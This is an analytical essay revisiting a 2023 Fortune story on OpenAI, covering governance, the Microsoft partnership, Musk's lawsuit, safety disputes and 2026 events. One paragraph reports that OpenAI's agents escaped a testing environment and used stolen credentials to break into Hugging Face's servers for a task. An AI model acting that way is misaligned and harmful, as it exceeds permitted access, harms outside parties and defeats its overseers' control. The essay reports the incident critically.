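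On 17 November 2023, four OpenAI directors fired Altman without consulting Microsoft, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nadella learned of it only minutes before Altman did. By the next evening Microsoft had prepared a new subsidiary, and on 19 November Nadella announced that he was ready to hire Altman and key members of the team. Many OpenAI employees were threatening to resign, and Microsoft estimated that taking on the staff would cost about $25 billion.

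Altman returned on 21 November with a new board. He had discussed candidates with Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, in text messages that GeekWire compared to "a shadow veto". Nadella testified that he had opposed Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to competitors. He said Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. Bret Taylor, who chairs the foundation, said the outgoing directors had technically appointed their successors, according to California Insider.

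The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, which supports Kahn's description. But in practice the board's control depended on the consent of OpenAI's employees, because it could not run the company without them. Those employees had little reason to support the board, and Microsoft had offered them jobs.

Kahn's list of OpenAI's key figures includes Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley, two of the four directors who voted to fire Altman. It omits a third, Helen Toner, although she was on the board when ChatGPT came out. The fourth, Ilya Sutskever, appears in the article only as a scientist. The list mixes directors with investors and donors, so it is a poor guide to who could remove the chief executive.

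### The end of the caps

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would abandon the capped-profit structure. Microsoft had the right to approve the change, so the two companies had to negotiate. They completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, turning the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. OpenAI put Microsoft's stake at about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. The agreement removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, and OpenAI committed to buying an additional $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud contracts.

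The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, lost its claim to everything above the caps and became a shareholder. Under the earlier terms, OpenAI's board could have cut Microsoft off from future models by declaring that the company had achieved AGI. An independent panel must now make that judgement, and Microsoft keeps its rights to the technology until 2032 whatever the panel decides.

Fortune (2025) reported that the foundation still controls the company, while GeekWire called it "a minority shareholder in the company it had once controlled". These descriptions may contradict each other less than they seem to, because a minority shareholder can control a company if it has the right to choose the directors. But the new structure may give other shareholders more influence, and future directors will have to consider investors whose returns are no longer capped.

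The companies loosened their partnership again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI can now offer all its products through any cloud provider, and Microsoft's licence to its technology is no longer exclusive (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a revenue share, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage as before through 2030, up to an undisclosed cap. The Information reported that the cap is $38 billion (Reuters, 2026), which OpenAI would reach after $190 billion in sales at a 20% share.

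Kahn had thought Microsoft's biggest reward might come from search. Bing had about 3% of the market and Google more than 90%. He calculated in his newsletter that raising Bing's share to 10% would probably cover the new $10 billion investment. Google had earned $150 billion from search in 2021, so an extra seven percentage points would be worth about $11.7 billion a year. He warned that people might click on fewer advertisements if a chatbot answered their questions directly.

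By October 2025, Microsoft's OpenAI shares alone were valued at about ten times its investment, a gain on paper that did not depend on Bing catching up. Kahn guessed that Nadella would look "very smart" within a decade, and by this measure Nadella did in less than three years. But Kahn may have understated the deal's cost by comparing $13 billion with Microsoft's annual profits. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it also had to divert scarce computing power from its own researchers.

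### Musk's departure and lawsuit

Kahn reported that Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 because of the demands of running SpaceX and Tesla. The article's list of key figures adds that Musk had mentioned conflicts of interest with Tesla's AI work. Both were Musk's public explanations, and the article omits the power struggle behind his departure. According to Quartz, Musk left after clashing with colleagues over OpenAI's direction and failing to bring it under Tesla. OpenAI says he had accepted the need for a for-profit structure in 2017 but wanted full control.

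Musk sued in 2024 and later added Microsoft as a defendant, arguing that it had helped OpenAI betray its charitable purpose. He testified that Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023 had convinced him OpenAI was abandoning its mission. The timing mattered because he had three years to bring his claims, and he would have met that deadline if he first had grounds to sue that month. But he had already tweeted in September 2020 that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft."

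On 18 May 2026 the jury decided after two hours that Musk had sued too late. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its original nonprofit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding and also dismissed the claim against Microsoft.

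## Altman's product strategy and the dispute over safety

The former employees Kahn interviewed had raised a narrower question than Musk's lawsuit did, whether the pursuit of products had pushed safety aside.

Altman became chief executive in May 2019, after running Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises start-ups. Kahn portrayed him as an entrepreneur with an unusual gift for raising money, not as a scientist. Under Altman, OpenAI raised very large sums to pay for computing, released products early, and concentrated its research on language models. It sold access to these models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to OpenAI's servers and receive an answer without giving the customer a copy of the model. Altman justified all this by pointing to the goal of AGI, which he said in a July 2022 tweet was "probably necessary for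 humanity to survive".

The dispute is hard to settle because OpenAI's conduct fits both its own account and that of its critics. A software company with no interest in AGI might well have made the same choices.

### Microsoft's influence on research

Several current and former insiders told Kahn that OpenAI's broad research agenda narrowed under Altman to mostly language. Some former employees said the pressure to work on LLMs grew substantially after Microsoft's first investment, partly because OpenAI could sell the models immediately. One complained that the focus had become "how can we create products".

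Altman and Sutskever defended the narrower agenda as the most promising path to AGI. Sutskever conceded that Microsoft's involvement had created an expectation of "some kind of a useful product" but insisted that the core of OpenAI's culture had not changed. Brockman argued that the partnership had kept OpenAI less commercial than it would otherwise have been, because Microsoft already employed thousands of salespeople and OpenAI did not have to hire its own.

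The court records support the scientific part of this defence. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that he and Kevin Scott decided to invest because they found OpenAI's work on LLMs more promising than other approaches. So OpenAI was already working on language models before Microsoft invested, although the money may have narrowed its agenda further.

Brockman's argument looks weaker. While negotiating the 2021 investment, Altman told Microsoft by email that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". According to Murati's deposition, he also told employees that Nadella and Scott saw the $100 million revenue target for 2022 as necessary to justify Microsoft's next investment. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales and marketing team and its business with large companies.

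In mid-January 2023, shortly before Kahn's article appeared, Nadella texted Altman to ask when ChatGPT would have a paid subscription. Altman said OpenAI was short of computing capacity and asked if Nadella had "any preference on when we do it". Nadella thought sooner was best.

Musk's lawyers selected the record, and a fuller one might look different. OpenAI earned less than a third of the $100 million and received the investment anyway, so either the target was never a strict condition or ChatGPT's success made it irrelevant. Brockman may be right that OpenAI would have been more commercial without Microsoft, since it would have had to find the money elsewhere. But the pressure from Microsoft was more direct than he or Sutskever suggested to Kahn.

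### The "fig leaf" and DALL-E 2

OpenAI's founders had promised to publish its research and release its code. The company later held back its advanced models, citing the danger of misuse. Former employees told Kahn that the company also had a commercial motive, because selling access through an API protected its intellectual property and revenue. One said that Altman and Brockman's talk of safety often seemed "just a fig leaf for business concerns" while the company dismissed real safety concerns.

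OpenAI answered that it still published far more research than other AI laboratories, but that does not address the charge about its motives. The safety argument for an API is sound whatever the motive, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can block dangerous requests and ban users. It loses that power once people can download the model.

The former employee cited the image generator DALL-E 2 as an example. OpenAI had limited access to it for fear of misuse, and the employee said the company reversed that decision as soon as Midjourney and Stability AI released rival products. OpenAI said it had widened access only after careful testing gave it confidence in its safety systems.

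| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | OpenAI previews DALL-E 2 to a small group of users |
| May | OpenAI starts admitting 1,000 people a week |
| 12 July | Midjourney opens its image generator to the public |
| 20 July | OpenAI begins inviting 1 million people from its waitlist and selling credits |
| 22 August | Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion for anyone to download |
| 28 September | OpenAI removes the waitlist |

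The July date for the expansion comes from OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), and the September date comes from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2* (2022). The timeline in OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) puts the expansion in June, before Midjourney's public opening. That is probably a mistake, because an archived copy of the post (OpenAI, 2022) gives July.

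The order of events is compatible with the accusation. OpenAI widened access eight days after Midjourney opened to the public, and dropped the waitlist five weeks after Stable Diffusion came out. But OpenAI had been admitting more people since May, so "quickly reversed" is a poor description. It is also unlikely to have planned a million invitations and a payment system in eight days, although it could have seen the competition coming.

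In the September post, OpenAI cited better filters against sexual and violent images and new techniques for detecting misuse. It gave no test results, so outsiders cannot judge whether these improvements were enough to justify the decision. Competition might also have weakened the safety case for restricting DALL-E 2, since restrictions would have prevented less harm once anyone could run Stable Diffusion on their own computer. Only internal messages or test results from that summer could show which reason mattered most.

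### The departures to Anthropic

Many of the dozen people who left in 2021 to form Anthropic had worked on safety, and some former employees attributed their departure partly to the changes at OpenAI. They could have objected to the 2019 Microsoft deal, the narrower research agenda and the sale of access to GPT-3, but not to the DALL-E 2 decision, which OpenAI made in 2022. Kahn quoted no founder of Anthropic on the subject, so his article does not show how much each change mattered.

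Sutskever "categorically" denied that OpenAI had put less emphasis on safety. He said safety had been "localized to one team" before the split, but now every team was responsible for it and safety work kept increasing. Giving every team responsibility can be good practice, because the people who build a system are well placed to notice its faults. It also makes his claim hard to check, because there is no single team whose staff and budget an outsider could count.

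OpenAI's handling of GPT-4 in the same months is good evidence for Sutskever's claim. The company finished training the model in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023. In the meantime it tested the model and had more than 50 outside experts try to make it behave dangerously. Executives were willing to hold back their best model even while they hurried out a chatbot based on an older one.

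### The case for early release

Murati told Kahn, "You cannot build AGI by just staying in the lab." She gave two reasons for releasing products early. The first was that developers learn how people use and misuse a model only by letting people use it. OpenAI had not known that writing software would be one of GPT-3's most popular uses. Its greatest fear had been political disinformation, but the most common malicious use was advertising spam. Her second reason was that society would suffer a smaller shock from powerful AI if people had already seen weaker versions.

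Altman was still making the argument about adjustment three years later. Fortune (2025) quoted him telling the talk-show host Jimmy Fallon that people needed "time to adapt, to give input", and that OpenAI could get this wrong. He also worried about the speed of change, saying the world had never adopted another technology so fast.

That speed is a problem for Murati's case, because early release gives people more time only if it doesn't also make stronger systems arrive sooner. Kahn reported that Google had kept its chatbot LaMDA from the public for fear of damage to its reputation, and that after ChatGPT it planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would take. Schools had no warning. Districts in New York, Baltimore and Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT on their networks, and some Australian universities went back to supervised exams on paper.

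Critics compared OpenAI's approach to handing out loaded guns to find out whether people would shoot one another. The comparison exaggerates the danger of the 2022 chatbot, but it identifies a real limit of learning from misuse, which only works if the damage can be repaired. OpenAI can improve its filters after a wave of spam, but a similar fix would not be possible after a catastrophe. Altman has since made a similar distinction. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he told Politico the world should "accept bounded risks" in return for the benefits of AI, but not catastrophic ones.

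#### Misinformation and cybercrime

Gary Marcus warned Kahn that generative AI was "a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society" because it cut the cost of producing false information to almost nothing. Kahn gave milder examples. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had banned answers written by ChatGPT because so many were plausible but wrong. The news site CNET had to correct many of its AI-written articles. Kahn wrote that CNET had used ChatGPT, but CNET said it had used a tool it designed itself.

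Marcus was right that the problem would persist. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found in August 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of its tests, up from 18% a year earlier. The tests did not measure how many people believe those claims, so they cannot confirm his larger prediction about society.

Maya Horowitz of Check Point feared that ChatGPT would let people who could not program become cybercriminals. Murati shared the concern and said OpenAI was researching ways to stop its models from writing malicious software, but had no easy fix. Horowitz's fear came true, at least with a rival's model. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal with little technical skill had used its Claude model to develop ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and sold it to others.

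ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find information they needed for a task. OpenAI disclosed the incident in July. The agents caused harm without anyone misusing them, and because they escaped during testing, keeping the model from the public would not have been enough to prevent it.

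#### The data labellers

Some of OpenAI's early safety work also harmed people. Kahn cited Time's investigation of a data-labelling company that OpenAI had hired. The company's workers in Kenya identified passages containing toxic language or graphic sex and violence. Labels like these can train a program to recognise harmful text, which developers can then remove from the training data or block in a chatbot's answers. Time reported that the workers took home less than $2 an hour and that some said the work had damaged their mental health.

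OpenAI told Time that the labelling was "a necessary step" in reducing violent and sexual content. That is a reasonable defence of the task, since somebody had to read such text for a filter to learn from it, but it does not explain the workers' pay or lack of protection.

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023, six months after Sutskever had praised the spread of safety work across all teams, OpenAI created a dedicated team, Superalignment, to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, and OpenAI promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

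The team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received close to that share. About half a dozen anonymous sources told him that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power, and that Murati was involved in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to his questions.

The promise was vague. One source said that OpenAI never told the team whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 without technically breaking its word. But OpenAI had announced the figure to show how serious it was, and it dissolved the team before the fourth year.

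Leike resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's "core priorities" for some time. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Goldman and Kahn (2024) noted that he also urged the remaining staff to change the company's culture from within.

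Leike's claim is much stronger evidence than the complaints in the 2023 article. It was specific, other people supported it, and he made it under his own name after running the work himself. He was, however, competing with product teams for scarce chips, and the leader of almost any research team would like more of them. Altman and Brockman thanked him and agreed that safety work had to grow with each new model, but they put more weight on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. So part of the disagreement was about which research would make AI safe, though that does not explain why OpenAI promised the computing power in the first place.

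Kahn also reported that staff who left OpenAI had to sign an agreement not to criticise it, or lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the provision, was "genuinely embarrassed" by it and would have it changed. The agreements help to explain why the former employees in the cover story stayed anonymous. They also make the small number of public critics before 2024 weak evidence of how many people were unhappy. That August, Fortune (2024) listed eight more people who had left, including the cofounder John Schulman.

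Sutskever's conduct complicates the assurance he gave in January 2023. Less than ten months later he voted to fire Altman and delivered the news himself. He soon said that he "deeply regretted" his part in it, left the board and never returned to work at OpenAI. The vote shows that he had stopped trusting Altman to run the company, at least briefly, but it does not prove that he had changed his mind about safety, since the directors' public complaint was about Altman's candour.

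### Safety rules and the dismissals of 2026

OpenAI has since put many of its safety commitments in writing. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, defines levels of dangerous capability in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. The company promises to test its models against these levels and to put safeguards in place before releasing any model that reaches a high level. It also publishes test results with its major models. Anyone can now compare OpenAI's actions with its promises, which was impossible with Sutskever's general assurance in 2023.

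A 2025 revision of the framework includes an exception that recalls the argument over DALL-E 2. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, provided it says so publicly. Critics can read this as permission to follow the least careful competitor, though OpenAI can answer that its restraint achieves less when people can get the same capability elsewhere.

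The company has also accepted some outside scrutiny. In August 2026 it backed a California law that requires AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report any loss of control over a model. It also asked the state to require monitoring during development. After the Hugging Face break-in, it asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently.

That investigation led to a new dispute. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Korbak said the company told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said OpenAI accused her of reading an executive's email,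 which it had given her access to for recruiting. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI said the three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals were "not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the violations in detail, so nobody outside the company can tell who is right. But the researchers also warned that current employees were afraid to speak up, which could be true even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals.

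### Altman's interview with Fortune

On 11 September 2026, three weeks before the dismissals became public, Altman spoke for an hour with Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell. The magazine published several articles based on the conversation. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said OpenAI should not train or deploy a model unless the company can make a credible case that people can control and monitor the model and that it follows human intentions.

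*OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that Altman did not think OpenAI could "push much further on capabilities" without progress on these problems. He said the industry could not let egos or "incentives for profit" get in the way. He also told Shontell that he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he had to pause or stop development (*Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, Shontell, 2026). A month earlier, he had told TIME that getting safety right mattered more than "any company's momentum" (quoted by ThePrint).

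These statements commit Altman more firmly than anything Kahn could quote from him in 2023, but making them required little sacrifice. Altman also said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because the safety concerns made this "an ill-advised moment". That would be a real sacrifice if safety were the only reason, but Ma (2026) noted in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that The New York Times had reported in June that OpenAI was already leaning towards a delay, and that the stock-market debut of Musk's SpaceX had been a major consideration.

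OpenAI's decision to pause training for two weeks that summer is better evidence, because the company gave up time in a close race with Anthropic and Google. It announced the pause only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Altman's new standard is more demanding, since it would require OpenAI to make the case for safety before it trains a model. Outsiders will be able to check whether he keeps to it only if the company shows them that case.
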